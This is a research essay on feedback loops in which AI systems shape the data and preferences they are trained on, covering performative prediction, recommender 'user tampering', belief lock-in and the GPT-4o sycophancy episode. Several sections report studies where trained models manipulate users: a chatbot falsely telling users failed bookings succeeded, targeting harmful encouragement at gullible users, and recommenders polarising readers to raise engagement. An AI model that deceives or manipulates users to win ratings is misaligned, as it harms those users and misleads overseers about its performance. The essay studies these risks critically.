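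A single campaign does not restore the connection. If a scandal suddenly lowers the tolerated level by 6, the later path of the harm is 5 lower than it would have been, but the harm climbs as fast as before and makes up the difference in 30 units of time. Stricter enforcement does slow the climb, from 0.17 to 0.02 per unit of time if people push back ten times as hard (k = 5). With a weak anchor, the same change lowers the final harm from 22 to 2.2 above r*. Strong correction can therefore make up for a weak anchor, provided people keep it up.

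### What the model leaves out

In the model, people never fully cancel the upward push, so there is always a gap for them to habituate to. In Barlas and Yasarcan's simulations, staff estimate how much performance is slipping and add that amount to their effort, which is why giving the announced goal half the weight was enough to bring them all the way back to it. If regulators likewise kept increasing their effort while any gap remained, and the push stayed constant, the harm would return to r* with any anchor, and without one it would stop rising. Endless drift therefore requires a push that correction never fully offsets. New AI capabilities might create one, but that is an assumption of the model.

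The model also leaves out standards that rise with good performance. Its tolerated level can fall towards a lower level of harm but never below it. The Systems Thinker describes "soaring" goals, which people raise each time they meet them, as in quality improvement programmes. People can also become stricter without any improvement, as the first critics of Google Glass did when they came to expect more privacy than Google offered.

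People also don't always revise a goal in proportion to the gap. Theobald et al. (2025) found that the revision depends heavily on self-efficacy, a person's belief in her own ability. The same may be true of a public. People who think no law could make chatbots safer may settle for the chatbots they have, while others who face the same gap demand a law. The speed of change may matter too. Meadows thought that people would act vigorously to correct a sudden collapse, but that during a slow decline they would forget how good things had been. In the model, however, people get used to both in the same way.

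The equations don't establish that r* is the right standard, either. When a higher tolerated level reflects learning, a strong anchor only delays that learning. Denrell (2025), in *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations*, makes a related point about firms that look for new methods when their results fall below their aspirations. The best aspiration level depends on how quickly a firm's environment changes, so a firm that never revised its aspirations could end up searching too much or too little.

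Finally, the model assumes that the system does not affect r*. This might be nearly true for decades if r* is set by a statute or an independent institution, but it might not be if r* is considered opinion, which people may form partly by talking to AI. If r* also moves towards the actual level of harm, at only a hundredth of the speed at which people get used to that harm, the harm never settles, even with the firm or weak anchor in place. With the weak anchor, it eventually rises by about 0.02 per unit of time, indefinitely.

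## Predictions that change what they predict

Election forecasters had to deal with a changing reference value long before AI firms did. A forecaster corrects her methods by comparing her forecast with the result, so the result is her reference value. But some voters who read the forecast abandon a candidate they expect to lose, and others turn out to help that candidate, so the forecast changes the result. A prediction is performative if its publication or use changes the outcome it predicts.

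The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the economist Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that economic forecasting was hopeless because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Herbert Simon answered this argument in 1954 by proving that a public election forecast can come true even though voters react to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved the same for price forecasts that year.

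### Forecasts that come true after publication

Let p be the published forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, and R(p) the share she receives once voters have read it. The forecast comes true if

p = R(p).

Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point of R, because R leaves it unchanged. A public forecast can therefore come true exactly when R has a fixed point.

Suppose the candidate would get 48 per cent of the vote after a forecast of 50 per cent, and raising or lowering the forecast by one point moves the result a fifth of a point in the same direction. A forecaster who publishes 48 will be wrong, because the candidate will then get 47.6. If she allows for this reaction and publishes 47.5, the candidate will get exactly 47.5.

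The general proof can be drawn in a square, with the forecast running along the bottom from 0 to 100 and the result up the side on the same scale. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve R starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, because no result is below 0. It ends on the right edge, on or below the diagonal, because no result is above 100. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, so at least one forecast comes true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem proves the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

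"Without lifting the pencil" means continuity, so a small change in the forecast must cause only a small change in the result. This is plausible when many voters react at different forecast levels, but it fails if everyone reacts at the same level. Suppose all drivers avoid a road when a navigation service puts the chance of a jam at a half or more, and all take it otherwise. A forecast of a half or more then empties the road and a lower one jams it, so no forecast comes true.

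The forecaster would need to know R to find the fixed point, because the proof does not locate it. There may also be several fixed points. For example, a candidate's supporters might be so easily discouraged that any forecast up to 45 per cent leaves her with 40 per cent of the vote, while any forecast from 55 upwards gives her 60. Between these, the result rises steadily with the forecast. Forecasts of 40, 50 and 60 would then all come true. If one forecaster published 40 and another 60, whichever forecast the voters read would be exactly right, but the candidate would lose under the first and win under the second.

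### Retraining on data the model has changed

Machine-learning firms deal with changing data by retraining their models on new data and deploying them again. This is a control loop in which the outcomes are the reference value and the prediction error is the error signal. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when the model also changes the outcomes. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

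Their main tool is the distribution map. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its predictions. The map D(θ) gives the distribution of data that people produce once the firm has deployed that model. Ordinary machine-learning theory assumes that D is the same for every θ. If Loss(θ′, D(θ)) is the average error of a model θ′ on the data that θ produces, retraining follows the rule

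θ_next = the θ′ that minimises Loss(θ′, D(θ)).

A stable point is a model that retraining on its own data leaves unchanged:

θ_S = the θ′ that minimises Loss(θ′, D(θ_S)).

An optimal point has the smallest error once people have reacted to it:

θ_O = the θ that minimises Loss(θ, D(θ)).

A stable model only has to perform better than the other candidates on the data that it has produced. To find the optimal model, the firm must judge each candidate on the data that candidate would produce.

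Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics fits two groups of borrowers. The model predicts a default rate θ above 50 per cent for group A and θ below it for group B. The actual rates differ from 50 per cent in the same directions, by μ + εθ, where μ is what the distance would be without the model's influence and ε is the strength of that influence.

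With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, a bank that starts by predicting a 50 per cent chance of default for everyone sees 60 per cent of group A default. It retrains, predicts 60 per cent and raises the interest rate, and 62 per cent default. When it retrains again, it predicts 62 per cent, and 62.4 per cent default. The predictions settle at θ_S = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.125, where the bank predicts that 62.5 per cent of group A will default, and that share does.

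The optimal point is θ_O = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.167. Here the bank predicts a default rate of 66.7 per cent for group A, while the actual rate is 63.3 per cent. Even so, the average squared error is slightly smaller than at the stable point (0.2333 against 0.2344). By exaggerating the difference between the groups, the bank pushes both default rates further from 50 per cent, which makes individual defaults easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, and group A fares worse under the optimal model than under the stable one.

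### When retraining settles

Retraining does not always lead to a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the data react weakly enough to the model. Three quantities decide what counts as weak:

- The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. They measure the shift with the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, as if both were piles of sand.
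- The convexity γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point.
- The smoothness constant L is a maximum for how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model change. (A large L means a less smooth loss.)

Retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/L.

To see why, suppose the deployed model lies a distance d from the stable point. Its data then differ from the stable point's data by at most εd, so the slope of the loss differs by at most Lεd. Because this slope rises by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum, the retrained model lies at most (εL/γ)d from the stable point. If εL/γ is less than one, every round brings the model closer. In the bank's case, each round shrinks the distance to a fifth of what it was.

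Perdomo and colleagues show that every condition is needed, giving counterexamples in which retraining never settles when any one fails. The jammed road is the simplest kind of failure. The service predicts a clear road, everyone takes it, and the retrained model predicts a jam. Everyone then stays away, and the next model predicts a clear road again.

When influence is weak, the stable and optimal points are also close together, at most a constant times ε apart. A firm that keeps retraining then does nearly as well as one that plans for people's reactions, but this is no longer assured as the influence grows.

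The framework has no memory, so the same model always produces the same data, however long people have lived with it. The basic version doesn't cover borrowers who slowly lose hope or a public that slowly gets used to a harm, though other researchers have added memory to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also mention the philosopher Ian Hacking's "looping effect", in which classifying people changes them and then changes the categories, but in the framework's equations the categories stay as the designers set them.

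### A signal the model cannot alter

Many models influence their data strongly. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that retraining can still settle if outcomes contain something that the model does not influence. Hardt's example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. Let f be the model's predictions and f* the stable signal, for instance the quality of the videos. A video's average watch time is then

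αf* + βf.

The weight α measures how much quality matters. The weight β measures the model's own influence, which arises because the platform displays videos more prominently if it expects people to watch them for longer. When the platform retrains, it may also add a penalty δ on large predictions. Each round then gives

f_next = (αf* + βf)/(1 + δ).

The distance from the fixed point is multiplied by β/(1 + δ) each round, so the predictions settle only if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. They then settle at αf*/(1 + δ − β). In the table, the predictions start at zero and α stays at 0.2.

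| Influence β | Penalty δ | Factor per round | Predictions after ten rounds | Final predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.89 f* | f* |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 5.2 f* | none: they grow without limit |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.60 f* | 0.67 f* |

In the first row, the model's influence is four times as strong as that of quality, yet the predictions end up equal to quality because the two weights add up to one. If β were 0.9, the predictions would settle at twice the signal. In the second row, each round amplifies the previous predictions by more than it corrects them. The penalty in the third row restores convergence but shrinks the predictions to two-thirds of the signal.

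Retraining therefore recovers the signal's direction but not its size. The model predicts twice as many minutes for a video that is twice as good, so it ranks videos correctly even when the predicted minutes are wrong, and the ranking is often all a platform needs. This result also weakens the common fear that a model trained on its own effects must drift further and further from reality.

However, the ranking is only reliable if the model influences every video equally. Hardt also gives the formula for unequal influence, under which the order can reverse. Suppose one video has a quality of 10 and another a quality of 5, with α at 0.2 and no penalty. If β is 0.5 for the better video and 0.8 for the worse one, perhaps because the worse one depends more on prominent display, their predictions settle at 4 and 5. The worse video then ranks higher, and the resulting data match that ranking.

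The result also assumes that the model cannot alter f*, the stable signal, which has the same role here as the anchor of a reference value. A video's intrinsic quality may meet this assumption, if such a thing exists, but a viewer's taste may not, because a year of recommendations can change it.

A small addition to Hardt's equation, invented here for illustration, lets the signal move a twentieth of the way towards the model's predictions in each round. With α kept at 0.2, β at 0.8 and δ at 0, the predictions and the signal still meet, but at a point made up of four-fifths of the original signal and one-fifth of the first model's predictions. If the signal moves a fifth of the way each round, as fast as the model does, the first model's predictions make up half. In both cases the final predictions match people's tastes perfectly, and the current data contain no sign that those tastes were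 once different.

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on text written by earlier models. If a tenth of the training data in each round is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the model's distance from the human text shrinks by a tenth per round, so about 35 per cent of it remains after ten rounds. If developers instead keep adding such batches to everything they have used before, halving the distance takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds. The model still eventually matches the human text, provided that human writing stays the same, but people who read and edit model output every day may start to write differently.

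### How far a platform can steer people

A firm can reduce its prediction errors in two ways. It can learn, which means fitting the model better to people as they are, or it can steer, which means moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how far a firm could go with the second method. Let z(u) be the current data of a person u, for example how long she watches a kind of video, and z_f(u) what the data would be if the firm took action f. Performative power is

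P = the largest value, over the firm's possible actions f, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u).

If P is zero, the firm can do no better than learn from current data. Hardt and colleagues compare such a firm to a price taker, a seller too small to affect the market price. A firm with a large P may gain by steering, which is why some recommenders score better by changing their users. In their simple market model, a monopoly has the most power, especially if it can personalise its decisions. Two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none, since people lose nothing by switching between them.

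That last result is about one firm at a time. If several AI firms train on similar data and their products push people the same way, a user who switches from one of these firms to another is still pushed that way.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power for web search. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before users saw them, without the search company's involvement. From September 2023 to January 2024 it recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 participants, almost all of them on Google. When the extension left the page alone, people clicked Google's first result in 43 per cent of cases. When it swapped the first two results, they clicked that same link in 24 per cent of cases. Moving the link down two places reduced its clicks by more than half.

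Whichever result came first got the most clicks, so each arrangement was close to a stable point. A search engine that ranked pages purely by clicks could have started with any of these orders, and the clicks would have supported it. But relevance also mattered, because Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension moved them there. In Hardt's terms, the clicks contained both a stable signal and the model's influence.

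Because the swaps were random, the experiment is good evidence that the order of results affects what people click. The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone, although the European Commission had reported a similar effect in the United Kingdom for a shift of two places. The experiment measured clicks, so it does not show that the order of results changed what people wanted to find. A firm could have great power over clicks without having much influence on people's standards.

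Without an experiment, it is hard to tell whether a model has changed its data or the world has changed for other reasons. In Hardt's equation, three successive models are enough to calculate β, but only if the signal and the strength of the influence stay constant throughout. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) propose a test in which the operator temporarily replaces some of the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern that flips at regular intervals, then checks whether the data follow the flips. In their trials on artificial data, the test usually found strong influence, but it also raised false alarms in up to 20 per cent of runs. It also requires giving some people deliberately arbitrary predictions, which a bank or a hospital could hardly justify.

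### Models trained on opinions they have shaped

Language models learn from what people write and from which answers people prefer. People then read the models' answers, and what they write next may enter the training data. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that this loop could lead a population to lock-in, a state in which a belief dominates and contrary evidence no longer shifts it.

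In the mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number. In each round, every person makes a new, imprecise measurement. Her private belief is the average of her own measurements. Her aggregate belief, which she passes on, also includes what the AI tells her. The AI combines everyone's aggregate beliefs and announces the result.

A trust matrix W records how much weight each party gives to the others. Its entry w_ij is 0 if i ignores j, 1 if i trusts j as much as herself, and in between if i discounts j's confidence. The AI gives each person a weight of λ₁, each person gives the AI a weight of λ₂, and people don't talk to one another, so all other entries are 0. If p is a list of how precise each party's private evidence is, and q a list of how precise they take their aggregate beliefs to be, then

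q_next = p + Wq.

The error is in the last term. A person treats the AI's announcement as independent evidence, although it already includes her own earlier opinion and everyone else's. She counts her own opinion twice, reports her increased confidence to the AI, and the AI passes it on to everybody.

One trip round the loop multiplies this borrowed confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. The AI adds up the confidence of N − 1 people, each discounted by λ₁, and each person then discounts the total by λ₂. The threshold is

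(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1.

When the product of the number of people and the two weights is below 1, borrowed confidence fades and everyone's aggregate belief approaches the truth. Above 1, borrowed confidence grows exponentially, while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, so five trips multiply the borrowed confidence about a thousandfold. New measurements soon have almost no effect, and the group stays at a false value set by its early errors. In Qiu and colleagues' numerical runs, this happened every time with a product of 1.1 and never with 0.9.

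The theorem concerns these aggregate beliefs, although the paper states it with the symbol for private beliefs. Private beliefs always approach the truth, because they average a growing number of unbiased measurements. Each person in a locked-in population therefore has enough evidence to correct the error but gives it almost no weight.

How easily lock-in occurs depends on how the AI combines opinions. If it adds up its users' confidence, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold with 100 people. If it averages their confidence instead, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the threshold becomes λ₂ = 1, so people would have to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, and that fact-checking and AI capabilities that do not come from human opinion work against lock-in. The model describes beliefs about a fact. For values,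 there may be no true number for the group to miss, but its members could still lose the ability to reconsider them.

Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and included whether population decline is good for future generations. The authority had no knowledge to offer beyond the group's opinions. On all four topics, opinions started widely spread on a scale from 0 to 1 and ended bunched near 0.1 or 0.9.

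The instructions may explain part of this. They described the authority as an expert, told the simulated people they were keen to learn, and forbade them to call the issue complex or avoid a clear stance. Nobody received new evidence. The simulation shows that the loop can produce agreement among language models under these conditions, which is weak evidence about people.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted more than five million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. They counted diversity as high if two concepts picked at random tended to be far apart in the tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely tied to morality,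 politics or religion.

The diversity of these concepts in users' messages fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. Qiu and colleagues also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the website switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, diversity turned downward after all three switches they could study. But for one of the GPT-3.5-turbo updates, most of the alternative measures showed no clear effect and one pointed upward. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six measures fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

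A sudden change at an update suggests that the update had some effect, but it does not show that the effect came from training on users' opinions. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, and people may use it for different tasks. People can also ask about fewer subjects without agreeing more about them. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early and propose randomised trials, which would be a better test.

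Laboratory experiments give more direct support for one part of the loop. Qiu and colleagues cite Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2024), who found that interacting with AI can amplify people's biases. In such experiments, people make simple judgements, such as sorting images into two classes, and the AI learns from judgements that are already slightly biased. Training can easily enlarge a small bias. If 55 out of 100 people call an ambiguous face sad, a model that matches as many of them as possible will call it sad every time. People who then trust the model's answers shift further in the same direction, and their new judgements would make a more biased training set than the old ones.

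In these experiments, researchers can control what the AI learns and what people see, which they cannot do with the WildChat data. But judging a face takes seconds and matters little to the person doing it. Friends, experience and other beliefs support someone's view of abortion, or of how safe a medical chatbot should be, so that view may resist the same pressure.

### Confirmed by the data, but not endorsed

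Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, where "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs". A model's stability is easy to check by collecting current data, retraining, and seeing whether anything changes. Checking that the model is optimal is harder, because current data do not generally show how people would have reacted to a different model.

Suppose the maker of a medical chatbot predicts that users will tolerate five dangerous answers in 10,000 conversations, and spends just enough on safety to reach that rate. Users get used to it. A year later, a survey finds that they tolerate five, and the firm concludes that it understood its customers. If the firm had predicted two and built a safer chatbot, users might have got used to two, and the survey would have confirmed that prediction instead. Either survey would be accurate, and the firm could repeat it every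 year without learning that users could have come to tolerate a different rate.

Even if a firm knew what people would come to do or accept under every possible model, it would not know which of these situations they would choose after comparing them. The bank correctly predicts that 62.5 per cent of group A will default, and each retraining produces the same figure, but those borrowers would have good reason to prefer the 60 per cent default rate they would have had if the bank's predictions had not affected them.

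## Recommenders and assistants that shape the preferences they serve

A video service can steer its viewers towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, even if nobody at the firm planned it. A program that learns by trial and error and is scored on engagement (how much people click, watch or come back) may start changing people's tastes because that raises its score.

### How training can reward a change of taste

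Suppose a viewer watches half of the cookery videos that the service suggests, however many it suggests. At first she watches only a fifth of the true-crime videos, but each suggestion makes her five percentage points more likely to watch the next one, up to a limit of 90 per cent. The table uses these invented numbers to show how many videos she would watch on average.

| Suggestions made | Videos watched if all are cookery | Videos watched if all are true crime |
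|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.25 |
| 30 | 15 | 21.75 |

Cookery always scores higher if the program's score covers only the next suggestion, but true crime scores higher over 30 suggestions because its weak early results lead to strong later ones that more than make up for them.

The program can learn this without any concept of taste. Early in training, its suggestions are partly random, so a few viewers get a long run of true crime. Their later sessions score well, and training makes the choices that preceded high scores more likely. After enough rounds, the program suggests true crime to every viewer like her. The engineers may have asked only for viewers who stay satisfied, and she is satisfied. She now watches nine suggestions in ten instead of five, and by her present taste the service has improved.

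Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why some tastes produce more engagement than others. A service may have more content for them, and people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. They also note that research groups at YouTube and Meta have used reinforcement learning to train recommenders for long-term engagement, which considerably improved the recommenders' performance.

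### Short-sighted programs with long-term incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how scoring a program only on the next click can fail to stop it from shaping users' preferences. The paper distinguishes between an incentive that is merely present, because some behaviour would raise the score, and one that the training method reveals, so that a capable learner would find it. An engineer may rely on an incentive staying hidden without knowing what keeps it hidden.

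Their test was a game that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the current score but takes a full point off the next one. A program that counts only its current score should always defect, and under ordinary training it almost always did. Krueger and his co-authors then added population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, programs often learned to cooperate, although the scoring rule for each still counted only the current move. Programs that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored well at selection time and were copied.

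The same thing could happen outside the laboratory. A firm might train several short-sighted recommenders, run each for a month and keep the one with the most engagement. This selection would favour long-term influence on users, even though no single recommender was trained to seek it.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. In the simulation, by design, putting an article at the top of the page always raised a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who weren't interested in the top article used the service less. Over 20 runs, predictions improved sooner with population-based training, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of readers changed too, usually until only one type remained. So even if no reader's interests change, a service can come to serve an easier set of tastes by losing the readers who are hard to predict.

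Context swapping, a proposed remedy, moves each program between separate groups of users so that it does not benefit from its own earlier influence. It worked in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) gave the name "user tampering" to cases where a recommender changes a user's opinions to raise later engagement. They call tampering learnable if influencing the user would raise the recommender's expected reward. The recommender exploits it if, in at least one situation, its suggestion differs from the one it would have learned to make if suggestions never changed users.

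They tested this with a recommender that makes 30 suggestions to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One of the five simulated users began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking either of the others. Whenever the recommender showed users an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent.

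With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their politics. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked but which hardened their views. For the rest of the session it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't try to shift the centrist user, because no article could change his views.

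However, the strategy got about as many clicks as a crude rule that chose sources at random for the first third of the session, then stayed with whichever had done best. Repeated training runs still ended in tampering. So a firm could end up polarising its users for almost no commercial gain, and its engagement figures would give it little reason to investigate.

In user tampering, the recommender changes the user, while its reward function continues to count clicks correctly. This differs from an agent altering its own reward function, as in the grid world where one square changes what counts as good. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that most known protections for reward functions do not carry over to user tampering. One that might is to reward the recommender for the engagement predicted by a fixed model of the user's tastes, but a user who became interested in politics on her own would then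 keep getting a feed suited to her old tastes.

### Measuring satisfaction by tastes the system did not shape

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wanted firms to estimate such changes before releasing a recommender. They trained a neural network on records of what users had seen and chosen. The network uses a user's history to infer her current preferences and predict how they would develop under a different recommender. The method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, but the network learns from the data how preferences change.

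They then had to decide which changes to worry about. Instead of defining bad ones, they named a few "safe shifts" that they trusted not to be especially harmful and measured how far a recommender departs from them. One safe shift is no change at all. Another is the change that would occur if the service made random suggestions, which stands in for the natural baseline. If x_t is the item a user chooses at time t, u_t her preferences under the recommender and s_t her preferences under a safe shift, the distance is the expected value of

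D = Σ (u_t · x_t − s_t · x_t).

Each product is the item's value under one set of preferences. D is large when people like what they get but would not have liked it under the safe preferences.

Carroll and colleagues simulated users so that they could check their estimates against preferences they could read directly. In line with a theory from economics, the simulated users drifted towards preferences that they expected the service to satisfy. The table gives the total value of what the users chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

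| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored on the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Scored on long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for leaving the safe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored best when judged by the preferences it had produced, so a satisfaction survey would have ranked it first. It scored worst when judged by the preferences its users started with or would have developed under random suggestions. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less far. The penalty largely solved the problem, but it reduced engagement by about 30 per cent compared with the unpenalised long-term system, more than the "slight expense" the paper describes.

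The penalised system still scored higher than the unpenalised one when the researchers evaluated both with their learned model of the users instead of the true one. But the unpenalised system's combined score was 7.17 under the learned model and 3.36 under the true one, so the estimate left out much of the harm. Random suggestions are a rough baseline because they also influence people, and which preferences ought to count is a separate question.

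None of these three studies involved human participants. In each, the researchers wrote the rule for how content changes users, and Carroll's group deliberately chose a setting in which influencing users would benefit the system. The results are good evidence that systems trained with common methods learn to use such a rule where one exists, but they provide no evidence of how strongly real people's tastes respond to recommendations.

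### Language models trained on approval

A chatbot can adapt its words to each person, and its makers can train it on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give its replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how such training affects Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. The model talked to simulated users played by other language models, and training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. They repeated this until ratings stopped rising, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

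What the model learned depended on the setting, and only some of it involved changing the user:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage them, which satisfied a wish they already had. It learned in a similar way to agree with users' political views, however extreme.
- When a booking tool failed, users who could not see the error gave better ratings if the model told them the booking had succeeded. This misled them about its performance and left their standard alone.
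- Some users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the model's later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more of them would try.

The smoking case comes closest to a moving reference, because the model gained by changing the person who would later rate it. It is also the one that Williams and his co-authors call unrealistic.

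In a more realistic version of the therapy experiment, only 2 per cent of users were gullible or overdependent enough to reward harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2 per cent from descriptions of their character and gave harmful encouragement only to them. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were the same as before training.

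Two safeguards gave mixed results. Adding conventional safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking setting, though, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them, which is harder to detect. Williams and colleagues point out that their argument holds even if only a small minority of real users reward such behaviour.

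Real users sometimes reward conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. They looked for signs that Claude could distort a user's beliefs or make moral judgements or value-laden decisions for her. Distortion of beliefs was the most common severe problem, occurring in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe problems got more approval than average.

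A model trained only on such ratings would learn to produce more of these conversations. The researchers did not follow people across conversations over time, so it is harder to tell whether the conversations changed anyone's values. Some users sent messages that the assistant had written for them and later regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". Their regret suggests that they still held the standard they had acted against.

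Some firms openly train chatbots for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in a social chat service. The developers tested new versions on randomly chosen users and compared engagement over a week. Version 11 raised engagement per active user by 18.2 per cent and version 14 by 11.2 per cent. They optimised version 12 too heavily for the ratings of a program that predicts which replies people prefer. The program rated the new version's replies higher 70.7 per cent of the time in conversations from real users, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9 per cent.

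The failure shows that real behaviour can correct a wrong prediction of what people like. The successes are harder to interpret. People may have talked more because the characters suited them better or because they had grown attached to them, and a one-week test cannot distinguish these explanations. The developers also compared each new version with the one already in service, so the tests would not show how successive versions had together changed users' expectations.

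*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalised models and raises the risk of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives end up in its users' preferences after long interaction. The paper does not measure this risk.

### GPT-4o: withdrawn for flattery, then defended by its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it markedly more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

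The training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

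The episode shows that quick ratings favour flattery that people may not want on reflection. It lasted only a few days, so it is very unlikely to have changed what people value. OpenAI had an anchor in its written description of how its models should behave, which discouraged flattery regardless of ratings. The company could judge the update against this description, but did so only after the release because its pre-release checks included no test for flattery.

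On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model as an option for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from that month. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 per cent said that people relied on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a campaign's hashtag are likely to feel more strongly than other users.

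OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the model was retired on 13 February. The figure was low partly because GPT-4o was no longer the default and free users had lost access to it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users objected partly because they found GPT-4o's successor cold.

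In the largest study of the campaign, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model sorted the posts by the reasons they gave, allowing up to two per post. Of the 22,879 posts with a clear reason, 37 per cent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 per cent the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equal alternative.

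The campaign may be a case of a changed standard. Its members certainly used their standard to control ChatGPT, since they judged the new models by what they liked in GPT-4o and pressed OpenAI to act. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back and says their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including improvements to personality.

It is less certain whether ChatGPT had changed that standard. Some campaigners may always have wanted a warm, talkative assistant and found one in GPT-4o. Others had spent months learning how to get good work out of it, so switching would have taken time even if their standard for good work had not changed. A third group may have come to want this model because they had used it for so long. Wu cites a 12-week study of 25 chatbot users in which relationships generally formed gradually through continued conversation, which makes the third explanation plausible. We can't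 tell from the posts how many people each explanation fits, because nobody recorded what the campaigners wanted from a chatbot before they used GPT-4o.

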